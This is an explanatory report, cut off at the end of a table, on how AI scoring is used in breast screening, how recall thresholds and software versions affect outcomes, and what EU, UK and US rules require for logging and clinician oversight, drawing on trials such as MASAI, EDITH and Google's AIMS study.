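# Clinician control of recall decisions and record-keeping for AI in breast screening

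## How screening mammograms are read and where AI enters

Breast screening uses routine X-rays, called mammograms, to find breast cancer while it is small in women who have no symptoms. England screens women from the age of 50 until they turn 71, at least every 36 months, under the *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* (2024). The Swedish programme starts at 40 and invites women every one and a half to two years, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. Since 2021 several European programmes have also run artificial intelligence (AI) software on the images, mostly within studies. The software scores how suspicious each examination looks, and people still decide which women come back for further tests. How much that human decision matters depends on how a programme organises its reading.

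### From the images to a recall

A radiographer takes four images, two of each breast from different angles, and two trained readers each assess them. This double reading is the usual practice in European programmes. The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), makes it mandatory in England, where the readers may be radiologists or radiographers with advanced training. Programmes differ on whether the second reader knows the first reader's conclusion. German readers work independently, English services can choose whether theirs do, and in the Swedish region of Skåne the second reader sees the first reader's assessment. The second read is meant to catch cancers the first one missed. In a meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues, double reading found an additional 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women.

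Recalling a woman means calling her back for further tests because her mammogram looks suspicious. The two readers sometimes disagree about whether to do this, and the decision then goes to arbitration, a review by a third reader or a panel, which some countries call a consensus conference. In Germany, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, if either reader finds an examination suspicious, both readers discuss it with a head radiologist, and the service recalls the woman only if the suspicion remains. English services follow local policy. Of the five that Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, three arbitrated only when the readers disagreed, while two arbitrated every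 recall that either reader proposed. The share of examinations going to arbitration ranged from 2.7% to 12.1%.

Recalled women attend an assessment clinic for more imaging, such as ultrasound or further X-ray views, and sometimes a biopsy. In England, the first appointment offered should be within three weeks of the mammogram. Most recalled women do not have cancer. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, which included 461,818 women screened with or without AI, 118 per 1,000 went to a consensus conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

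Everyone else returns to routine screening, and the programme can find out only later whether that decision was right. Some will have an interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. Others may still have an undetected cancer at the next round.

### The basic measures

In a hypothetical example, a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 100 have a breast cancer that will be found before their next screen. The programme recalls 400 women, of whom 80 have cancer and 320 do not. Of the 9,600 women it does not recall, 20 have a cancer that appears later as an interval cancer.

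| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Recalled women as a share of all women screened | 400 / 10,000 = 4% |
| Sensitivity | Recalled women with cancer as a share of all women with cancer | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Specificity | Women without cancer and without a recall as a share of all women without cancer | 9,580 / 9,900 = 96.8% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | Women with cancer as a share of recalled women | 80 / 400 = 20% |
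| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened | 8 per 1,000 |
| Interval cancer rate | Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened | 2 per 1,000 |

Because so few women have cancer, a small change in specificity greatly changes the number of women without cancer who are recalled. One percentage point is 99 women in this example, more than the number of cancers the programme finds. English standards therefore require recall rates below 9% at a woman's first screen and below 4% at later ones. But according to *Breast screening*, services that recall fewer than 2% of women overall are more likely to have low cancer detection rates.

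Sensitivity depends on which cancers a study counts. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months, and their AI system had a sensitivity of 54.1% when they included interval cancers and cancers found at the next round. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. Retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite found highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram in about 20–30% of interval cancers.

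### Score, threshold and flag

AI software for mammography uses the images to score how suspicious an examination looks. It flags the examination if the score is at or above a threshold, which many papers call the operating point. People choose this threshold and can change it without changing the trained model that produces the score.

A high score means that an examination looks more suspicious than most, which is easy to misread as a high probability of cancer. In MASAI, the Swedish trial that Lång and colleagues ran, the software Transpara scored examinations from 1 to 10, on a scale its makers had calibrated so that about a tenth received each score. A 10 therefore put an examination in the most suspicious tenth. Earlier studies with the same version had found 87–90% of screen-detected cancers in that group. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that is roughly five cancers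 for every 100 women who score 10.

One installation can also have several thresholds at once. In MASAI, examinations with a score of 10 went to two readers, those with a score of 8 or more had marks available on the image, and the top 1%, set by a cutoff of 9.8 on the continuous scale, received a special label. The German study used a different product, Vara, with scores from 0 to 1 and two separate models. One model tagged about 60% of examinations as normal, and the other raised an alert on about 1.5%.

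An AI system now scores the same 10,000 hypothetical women from 0 to 100. We assume for simplicity that every flag leads to a recall.

| Threshold | Women recalled | With cancer | Without cancer | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| 80 | 400 | 80 | 320 | 20 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 90 | 910 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 finds 20 more cancers but causes 230 more unnecessary recalls, or about 12 for each extra cancer. Lowering it again to 60 finds another 10 cancers but adds 590 unnecessary recalls, or 59 for each. Human readers face a similar trade-off. ecancer's *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers* reports on a large study in which lower recall rates were associated with more cancers between screens. With AI, however, someone sets the trade-off for all women at once, before any reader has opened their images.

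### The roles AI can take

AI leaves the most to people when its role is to mark suspicious areas. Readers in MASAI looked at each examination first without the software's marks and then with any it had made. The radiologist is free to ignore a mark. The European Society of Breast Imaging regards all current commercial AI tools for breast imaging as optional aids of this kind, in recommendations set out by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*.

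AI can also act as a check after the human read. Radiologists in the German study first judged the examination without seeing any alert. If they found nothing suspicious and the score was above the alert threshold, the software showed them the region it had flagged, and they either changed their assessment or rejected the alert. In one group of EDITH, an NHS trial that the University of Warwick plans to run with 660,000 women, the AI also looks for cancers after the expert has read the images. AI can instead serve as a third reader, as in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises. There, examinations above a preset score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them. An AI alert could therefore be dismissed in Sweden by a panel, rather than by the reader who had just judged the examination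 normal, as in Germany.

Triage is the first role that reduces human reading. The AI scores each examination first, and the score determines whether one person or two will read it. In MASAI, one person read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. A second EDITH group uses the same approach. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that one expert checks the images if the AI finds a low likelihood of cancer, and two do so if it finds a high one. Readers in both trials know the AI's result when they read the images.

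If the AI replaces the second reader altogether, one person reads each examination that the AI can process. Kelly and colleagues designed their system for this role and tested it without affecting anyone's care. Disagreements between the human and the AI would go to arbitration, so people would do fewer initial reads and more arbitration. The system could not process some examinations, such as those of women with breast implants or with missing views, and these would still need two human readers.

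In the most automated arrangements, the AI clears or recalls some women with no human read. Eisemann and colleagues considered a hypothetical in which the 56.7% of examinations that the software had tagged as normal went straight to a normal result. A Norwegian proposal appears to do something similar. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe it as sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist after an initial AI reading, which would save about 70% of human reading. Removing one of two readers can save at most half, so a 70% saving implies that some women's images would have no human reader. MASAI partly automated recalls. Its readers were instructed to recall the women with the top 1% of scores except for obvious false positives, so a human could still veto a recall.

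### Deciding to recall and deciding not to

In these arrangements, arbitration deals with cases that somebody has questioned. If the AI places a woman in the low-likelihood group and her one reader sees nothing wrong, there is no disagreement to arbitrate, and her result is final after a single human read. Descriptions of these arrangements often say simply that the clinician decides. On its page about EDITH, the University of Warwick promises that a human expert will read all images and that standard human arbitration will make the final decisions.

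"The clinician decides" therefore covers two decisions, and the human safeguards on them can be quite unequal.

| Arrangement | What a recall takes | What a decision not to recall can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| English double reading, arbitrating disagreements only | Two readers, or one reader and arbitration | Two readers |
| German double reading | One reader's suspicion, upheld by a conference of at least three radiologists | Two readers |
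| Triage in MASAI, scores 1 to 9 | One reader, with the option of a consensus meeting | One reader and the AI |
| AI as second reader, in the design of Kelly and colleagues | One reader and the AI, or arbitration | One reader and the AI |
| The hypothetical of Eisemann and colleagues, examinations tagged normal | No recall is possible | The AI alone |

According to the ISRCTN registry entry for a trial of another AI system, Mia, two people read every case without seeing the AI's opinion. If both readers and the AI agree not to recall, that decision is final. But if they all agree to recall, the case still goes to consensus arbitration.

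The extra step on recalls is meant to spare women needless tests, but it cannot find a cancer that no one has flagged. According to NHS guidance, an arbitrator can raise specificity but not sensitivity. A programme could thus have two or three experienced people decide every recall and still shift much of the risk of a missed cancer onto one reader and an AI score. That reader may also be inclined to trust a low score because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

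Decisions not to recall are also far more common than recalls, accounting for 958 of every 1,000 women in the German study, and their errors take longer to discover. The assessment clinic usually identifies an unnecessary recall within weeks, but in England a missed cancer may go undetected until the next screen, up to three years later.

### Versions, thresholds and dates

By then the AI system may no longer be the one that scored her mammogram. During the German study, which lasted about twenty months, the software's makers updated it ten times, from version 1.0.5 to 2.6.2, and replaced the underlying models three times. The threshold can also change within a single version. Kelly and colleagues changed theirs after about two weeks, so two women with identical scores, screened a few days apart, could have had different results from the AI. Without a dated record of versions and thresholds,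 no one can tell later which system gave the advice or whether it would have flagged the woman. The radiologist's report may not help, since Schiaffino and colleagues advise that a radiologist can overrule the AI without explaining why in the report.

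## What laws and screening rules require

European law will require software companies and hospitals to log what an AI system does. For breast screening, this duty starts only in August 2028, and logs must be kept for at least six months. The main law is the AI Act, an EU regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. It divides those duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which in breast screening would be the hospital or screening programme that uses it.

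The EU AI Act treats AI mammography software as high-risk because it is a medical device. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* that an AI device is automatically high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for classes IIa, IIb and III, which include software that informs diagnostic decisions.

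### The AI Act, duty by duty

The provider is responsible for logging because it is part of the system's design. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Article 12 specifies what a log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and not for mammography systems. The biometric logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. A draft European standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), makes the same distinction, with general categories of event for high-risk systems and a separate section of fields for biometric ones.

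The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A reader must therefore be free to recall a woman with a low score as well as to dismiss a flag.

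Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to look at every mammogram. It sets a number of reviewers only for biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. It is debatable whether this covers a decision not to recall a woman, because her situation does not change that day but a missed cancer could change it greatly.

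Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that a duty resting mainly on providers deals adequately with over-reliance, whether it comes from the system's design or from the setting in which people use it. The duty is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a hospital's training mentions automation bias but cannot easily check whether a radiologist was aware of it after reading hundreds of normal examinations that week.

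Article 19 of the Act, as worded on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* page, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers for the logs they control. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold most of the logs, and a hospital that wants them later will need a contract that gives it access.

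The six-month minimum is short for screening, because a Swedish hospital that kept a log only that long would delete it at least a year before the woman's next screen and before many interval cancers were found. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" gives a reason to keep logs longer. The software is meant to help find cancers at screening, and nobody can judge whether it did so until the interval between screens has passed. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period.

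The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the rest of the deployer's duties. A hospital must use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, before anyone else. The duty to follow instructions could also limit a hospital's choice of threshold if the instructions specify a value or range.

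Article 26 does not require a hospital to tell a woman that AI helped to read her mammogram. Its duty to inform people applies to systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Mammography software is classed as high-risk because it is a regulated product, so this duty does not cover it. National law or a trial's ethics approval may still require the hospital to tell her.

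### When the duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It set a separate date for each of the two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The December 2027 date, which news coverage often gives first, does not apply to mammography software.

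| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers have duties on staff knowledge of AI, which the Omnibus softened in July 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can limit AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
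| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers must comply for systems intended for public authorities, including older systems |

For now, a hospital's main duty under the Act is to support its staff's understanding of AI. This duty does not require the hospital to guarantee that any one person reaches a particular level.

If a provider puts a system on the market before August 2028, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The cutoff applies to the first unit sold or supplied, so a hospital could buy the same unchanged model in 2029 without bringing it under the new rules. For systems intended for public authorities, the exception ends in 2030. That end date would apply to many screening programmes if the hospitals that run them count as public authorities.

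The law firm Cobalt points out that it is unclear what counts as a significant change. The makers of Vara, for instance, replaced its underlying models during the German study, which looks like a change of design. A hospital that moves its threshold from one permitted value to another has probably not changed the design, though this may affect who is recalled far more than a new model would. A dated record of versions would help establish whether a system had come under the Act.

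The European Union has also allowed the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, which could reduce these duties for medical devices. Those articles cover logging, human oversight and the provider's retention of logs, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. The oversight duty would not be easy to remove, because medical device law has no specific equivalent, as Shojaei and colleagues found.

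The second change, a Commission proposal of December 2025, would go further. It would make device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, which still described the revision as forthcoming in mid-2026. The Omnibus has already made a similar change for machinery, and the Commission must now write the Act's requirements on logging, oversight and the provider's log retention into machinery law. It does not have to carry over Article 26. If medical devices followed exactly the same path, the hospital's own duties under that article would be most at risk of disappearing.

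### What medical device law already requires

Until 2028, most of the binding duties come from the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 and fall mainly on the manufacturer (the "provider" in the AI Act). The manufacturer must plan how to monitor the device after sale, collect data from real use, and update its assessment of safety and performance. It has two days to report a serious public health threat, ten for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health, and fifteen for other serious incidents.

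The MDR also requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in non-serious incidents and expected side effects, and the AI Act has no equivalent requirement. This kind of reporting suits screening because every programme misses some cancers, so a rise in misses after an update is much stronger evidence that the software has failed than a single missed cancer. The manufacturer can detect such a rise only if hospitals send it their outcomes, and can link it to the update only if someone has recorded the dates of updates.

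Every device carries a unique identifier, and Annex VI of the MDR requires a new one when a software change, such as a modified algorithm, affects performance, safety, intended use or the interpretation of data. For a minor revision, such as a bug fix, the manufacturer changes only the part of the identifier that distinguishes production versions. The manufacturer must therefore be able to tell one version from another. EU law requires hospitals to store identifiers only for the highest-risk implants, although member states can extend this to other devices. These rules do not require a screening service to record which software version produced each woman's score. The identifier also need not change when a hospital adjusts its threshold within the range the manufacturer allows.

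### Both laws applied to one system

Shojaei and colleagues, specialists in AI, radiology and law, show how the two laws would fit together in a radiology department, using the example of a system that reads prostate MRI scans and sorts patients into three groups. If the system rules out clinically significant cancer with high confidence, its output becomes the final diagnosis with no radiologist involved. Radiologists review the men it clears with low confidence and those it classifies as likely to have cancer. The group in which the AI decides alone resembles the hypothetical in the German breast study.

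The team compared the MDR and the AI Act article by article and sorted their post-sale duties into ten groups. It found the most overlap in planning the monitoring and investigating serious incidents. The MDR goes further on reporting trends, while the AI Act goes further on logging and, most clearly, on human oversight. The MDR's closest provision on oversight is a general requirement for safe software, which could imply a way to override the system but doesn't make anyone responsible for overseeing it.

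The manufacturer had to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs was six months. A company could therefore still have a full description of version 2.1 years after the last record that it had cleared a particular patient was deleted.

Shojaei and colleagues recommend that logs record the AI's decision and confidence score, the model version, the scanner settings, the time, and any override. If an update changes the triage threshold, they say the hospital should record who approved it, what checks they made and whether they introduced temporary safeguards, such as sending borderline cases to radiologists. These are sensible ways to comply, but they are considerably more specific than the legal articles the team derived them from. The study was a legal analysis of an imagined installation, so it does not show whether a busy department could keep such records.

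Shojaei and colleagues found that Article 14's oversight requirement could mean either that someone at the hospital verifies each output or that someone checks that the system as a whole is working properly. If an expert had to verify every case, the triage would save no work. They prefer that radiologists regularly check a random sample of the cases the AI has cleared, and that uncertain cases always go to a person. They would not rely mainly on clinicians' vigilance, which can fade with routine use and pressure to work quickly.

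A random sample of the examinations that an AI system clears will contain few missed cancers, because cancers are rare in breast screening. Suppose that the system cleared 50,000 women and missed 25 cancers that a radiologist could have seen. If radiologists reread 2% of the examinations, they would look at 1,000 and find an average of 0.5 missed cancers. Such a sample could show that the software was failing to process images or was clearing obviously abnormal ones, but detecting a modest loss of sensitivity would take years of sampling.

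### The position in the United Kingdom

The English programme has the stricter rule on human reading. It requires double reading, with no exemption for services that have AI, so the software cannot replace either reader outside research. Trials such as EDITH can test whether one reader is enough for some women. The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain.

Changes to the NHS Breast Screening Programme go through the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) described the evidence the Committee would want before recommending AI. The Committee has since replaced this guidance, now marked as withdrawn, with an evidence review and a position statement. The guidance remains a useful example of how a screening body can regulate updates and human involvement in more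 detail than general AI law does.

The guidance required applicants to return to the Committee for significant modifications, but not for routine upgrades that did not fundamentally alter the test's performance. The criteria for telling them apart were accuracy and impact. By those criteria, lowering the threshold so that recalls doubled would be a significant modification even if the software had not changed. For systems that learn continuously, the Committee preferred periodic updates across the whole programme, each after an evaluation, because constant small updates might cause the system to drift.

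The guidance also called for different evidence depending on how much people would interact with the AI. If readers would see the AI's prompts, accuracy on stored images would not be enough, because readers may behave differently in a test than in a clinic, particularly if the test contains many more cancers than usual. The guidance suggested trials that randomly assign women to ordinary double reading or to the proposed arrangement with AI. It also counted AI used as a second reader or a triage tool as involving people, because each use changes which cases the remaining readers see and what they expect to find.

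Device law in Great Britain is separate from the screening rules and from EU device law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which since June 2025 have included more detailed duties on manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. The Royal College of Radiologists publishes guidance on introducing AI in imaging departments, but this is professional advice and cannot exempt a screening service from double reading. Even if a company has every approval it needs to sell a system as a replacement for the second reader, an English screening service would still need two human readers.

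### Changes approved in advance in the United States

American law deals most directly with updates. Since December 2022 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has had explicit statutory power to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its application to market the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the specified changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

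Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan for changing a device has three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will develop, test and release them, including the performance an update must reach. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control those risks. For example, a mammography company might plan to retrain its model on images from a new type of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if sensitivity and specificity on a fixed test set did not fall below stated limits.

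Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the first assessment. Under both sets of rules, one approval can cover several versions, so the approval date is little help in working out which version was running on a given day. The FDA expects companies to update the labelling when they make a planned change, but a hospital might install the update weeks after its release, so the labelling may not show which version the hospital was using.

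US federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram and the report to carry that physician's name. They do not require double reading. Clinics must keep the images and reports for at least five years, or ten if the woman has no further mammograms there. The rules do not require a corresponding entry for the AI, so years later a patient could find out who had read her mammogram but have no way to learn what the software had shown that physician.

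### What the rules leave out

None of these rules expressly requires a screening service to record the threshold that applied to each examination. Article 12 comes closest, and a regulator could reasonably argue that a change of threshold is an event relevant to monitoring. If so, a log of threshold changes might be enough, because the time of an examination would show which threshold applied. But a provider could also argue that it had met Article 12 by logging errors, interruptions and software updates. The European standard could settle this if its final version listed threshold changes among the events to log.

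The rules are equally vague about the reader's part in the decision. They do not require a service to record whether a reader saw the AI's score before forming an opinion, or why a reader rejected a flag. Without a record of whether the reader saw the score first, nobody can tell if a reader who agreed with the AI did so independently or followed it. Lawmakers specified this kind of detail for biometric systems, where the list of fields includes the names of the people who checked a result, but not for medical devices, perhaps because they expected device law and clinical records to cover this.

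### Whether people can do what the rules ask

A more basic objection is that people may be unable to provide the oversight that the law requires. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that research did not support their reliance on human oversight. People struggled to judge when an algorithm was wrong, and they often failed to improve its decisions when they stepped in. Such a policy could then make matters worse, because a government could use the presence of a human supervisor to justify a faulty algorithm and could also blame that person for its errors.

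Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, makes a similar point in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He warns that too many people stop worrying about an AI system once they hear that a human is checking it.

Breast screening is better suited to human oversight than many of the uses that concerned Green. Readers can do the whole task without the software, and they have usually done so for thousands of women. Programmes also eventually learn who had cancer, so they can measure whether human intervention helped. But readers gained this experience without AI, so it does not establish that they can recognise the AI's mistakes when they see its score. Testing that requires experiments on readers and trials.

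Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it was appropriate and that the planned form of oversight worked. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. A law that required a tested procedure, instead of a person with the title of overseer, would also answer much of his criticism of oversight rules. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest doing this within the AI Act by having the technical standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias. A second article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes what an inspector might ask for: a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, a route for escalation, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

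These items would show that an oversight procedure exists and that staff use it, but not that it catches errors. The withdrawn UK guidance went further and called for evidence of how accurate readers and AI were together in real screening before the programme adopted the AI. Such a test is expensive, and its results apply to the software and threshold that readers had at the time. Neither the EU's rules on substantial modification nor an FDA change plan necessarily requires readers to be tested again after each update, even if the new version makes mistakes they have not learned to expect.

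## Studies on stored images and in silent running

Researchers can test how accurately an AI system scores mammograms without letting it affect anyone's care. The cheapest way is to run it on stored images. A screening programme already has records of what happened to the women it screened several years ago, including which of them later had an interval cancer, so researchers can compare the AI's flags with those outcomes. They can also try many thresholds on the same images.

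The outcomes are incomplete because the programme did further tests only on the women its readers recalled. If the AI flags a woman whom the readers returned to routine screening, she had no further tests at the time, so researchers have to judge the flag by what happened later. If she had an interval cancer two years later, they may credit the AI with finding it, although further tests at the time of screening might have found nothing. In studies that count only the cancers found at screening, the AI can find as many cancers as the programme's final decisions did but never more, because those decisions led to the detection of every cancer counted.

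In silent running, the software receives new mammograms rather than stored ones, as it would in routine use, but the people who decide on recall do not see its output. Some hospitals call this shadow mode. In an NHS study of AI for chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's results, which the team used to choose the settings for later use. Silent running also tests whether the software works with a hospital's computers and with the current images from its machines. There is no formal guidance on how to do it, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and monitor AI, and researchers differ in what they call it and what they report.

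Neither design shows how a reader would respond to the AI, because the readers made their decisions without it. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, likewise says that silent running cannot directly establish whether the software would save work or change clinical decisions. Any figure from these studies for a reader and an AI working together is calculated using an assumption about what the reader would have done.

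### A preset threshold in Scotland

An early warning about thresholds came from *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023), which tested the commercial system Mia on 55,916 stored examinations from NHS Grampian in north-east Scotland. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1. At the threshold of 0.1117 supplied by its maker, Kheiron, it flagged 48.3% of the examinations in the test set, whereas the service itself had recalled 5.0% of women. Mia flagged 298 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, but this is much less impressive for a system that flags almost half of all examinations.

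Mia nevertheless ranked the examinations well. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen woman with cancer had a 95% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The main fault was therefore the choice of threshold.

Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several makes of X-ray machine, including an older Hologic model, but not on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions that Grampian used. The researchers therefore gave the company 16,204 examinations to set a local threshold, and it chose 0.2938. This exposed a second problem, which was that the share of examinations Mia flagged had jumped on each of four X-ray machines, at different times. The headers, which are data the machine stores with each image, showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

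Mia's monthly recall rate rose roughly threefold after the machine software was upgraded, although Mia itself had not changed. The rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new. The upgrade did not seem to affect the human readers. The first reader's recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, with no loss of sensitivity or specificity.

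Kheiron then set separate thresholds for images from before the upgrade (0.2712) and after it (0.4319). With these thresholds, Mia flagged 13.0% of the test examinations and 91.4% of the screen-detected cancers, compared with 5.4% and 86.1% for the first reader. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers.

A rate of 13.0% is still far above what British programmes accept, partly because Kheiron chose thresholds that made sensitivity and specificity as close to equal as possible. Since nearly all screened women are free of cancer, a specificity of about 88% means flagging about 12% of screened women. A service that wanted Mia to flag 5% would have needed a higher threshold.

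A record of Mia's versions and thresholds alone would have shown nothing unusual when its recalls tripled. To explain the jump, a service also needs the dates its X-ray machines changed. De Vries and colleagues did not have exact dates even for their own analysis. Their published code selects between the two thresholds using "estimated dates" for the upgrades, each the first of a month. An examination from the weeks around an upgrade could therefore have received the wrong threshold. The image headers helped the team find the cause, but a header written when the X-ray is taken cannot show which threshold an AI system applied afterwards.

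Local calibration also needs more data than a small service may have. Few women with cancer had been screened after the upgrade, so the researchers had to add 35 cancer cases to make the new threshold less sensitive to chance. They doubted that many centres could do this alone and suggested a national framework with representative datasets.

### Google's system on stored images

The Scottish study covered one product at one service. AIMS, the research programme in which Kelly and colleagues tested version 1.2 of Google's system, was much larger. The team, which included Google researchers and NHS staff, selected 25,000 women from each of five services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. After exclusions, 115,973 women remained, of whom 876 had a cancer found at screening, 336 had an interval cancer, and 789 had a cancer found at the next screen. Without the later cancers that the long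 follow-up added, the AI could not have flagged more cancers than the programme's final decisions had found.

| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers within 39 months | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

In this sample, the AI flagged about 208 more women with cancer than the first reader did, and about 1,000 more women without it. That is roughly five extra false alarms for each extra cancer flagged, a better ratio than at the steps in the earlier invented example.

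The AI could have passed the study's formal test with a much worse result. Before the study began, the team agreed that the AI would pass on specificity if it was no more than five percentage points worse than the first reader. The researchers call this margin stringent by the standards of earlier studies, but it would have allowed the AI to flag about 5,700 more women without cancer, more than doubling the number of false alarms. Knowing that an AI system was "non-inferior" on specificity therefore gives little indication of how many extra women it would flag.

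The AI's advantage came largely from cancers that the programme had not found at the time. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the cancers found at the next screen. Among the interval cancers it flagged, it identified the correct breast in 88.0% but the exact lesion in only 58.1%. A person would have to act on the flag, and an arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious at the marked spot might reasonably dismiss it, so well under a quarter of interval cancers might be found earlier.

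The results also differed between first and later screens. At a woman's first screen, the AI flagged 7.1% of examinations and the first reader 11.8%, with no loss in cancer detection. This is probably because readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, whereas the AI always worked from the four current images. At later screens, the AI flagged more women than the readers did. An overall recall rate combines the two groups, so a service with many first-time attenders would have a different rate at the same threshold.

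Kelly and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the AI replaced the second reader. Initial human reads would fall by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration reads would rise by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Assuming that an arbitration read takes as long as five initial reads, the team estimated that total reading time would fall by 32.1%. One human reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two readers had caught. The team could count the cancers that would reach arbitration but not know what the arbitrators would decide, which it tested in a companion experiment.

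The choice of women may also have made the results look somewhat better. The team replaced most women who had no follow-up screen with women who had one, to be sure that those counted as healthy really were. This probably left women who attend irregularly, sometimes because of poverty, underrepresented.

Google's system recalled 10.9% of women on images from the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian, Scotland, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic model. Only 4,692 examinations came from the newer machines, so the difference had little effect on the overall figures. It mattered much more once the team moved to hospitals where the equipment had changed.

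### The same system in silent running

From late November 2023 to early February 2024, Google's system scored new examinations at two London services with 12 screening sites. The final analysis included 9,266 examinations. Half of the system's results were ready within 17.7 minutes of the screen, while the median wait for a first human read was about two days. The team had used each service's older images to choose a starting threshold for that service.

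After about two weeks, the team reviewed the results and found that the AI was flagging far more women than planned. The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted arbitration rate to stay below 2.5 times the rate with human readers alone. The team raised the threshold at both services and began a new period of monitoring.

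| | Examinations | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 1,358 | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 1,862 | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 2,320 | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 3,726 | 10.0% | 4.7% |

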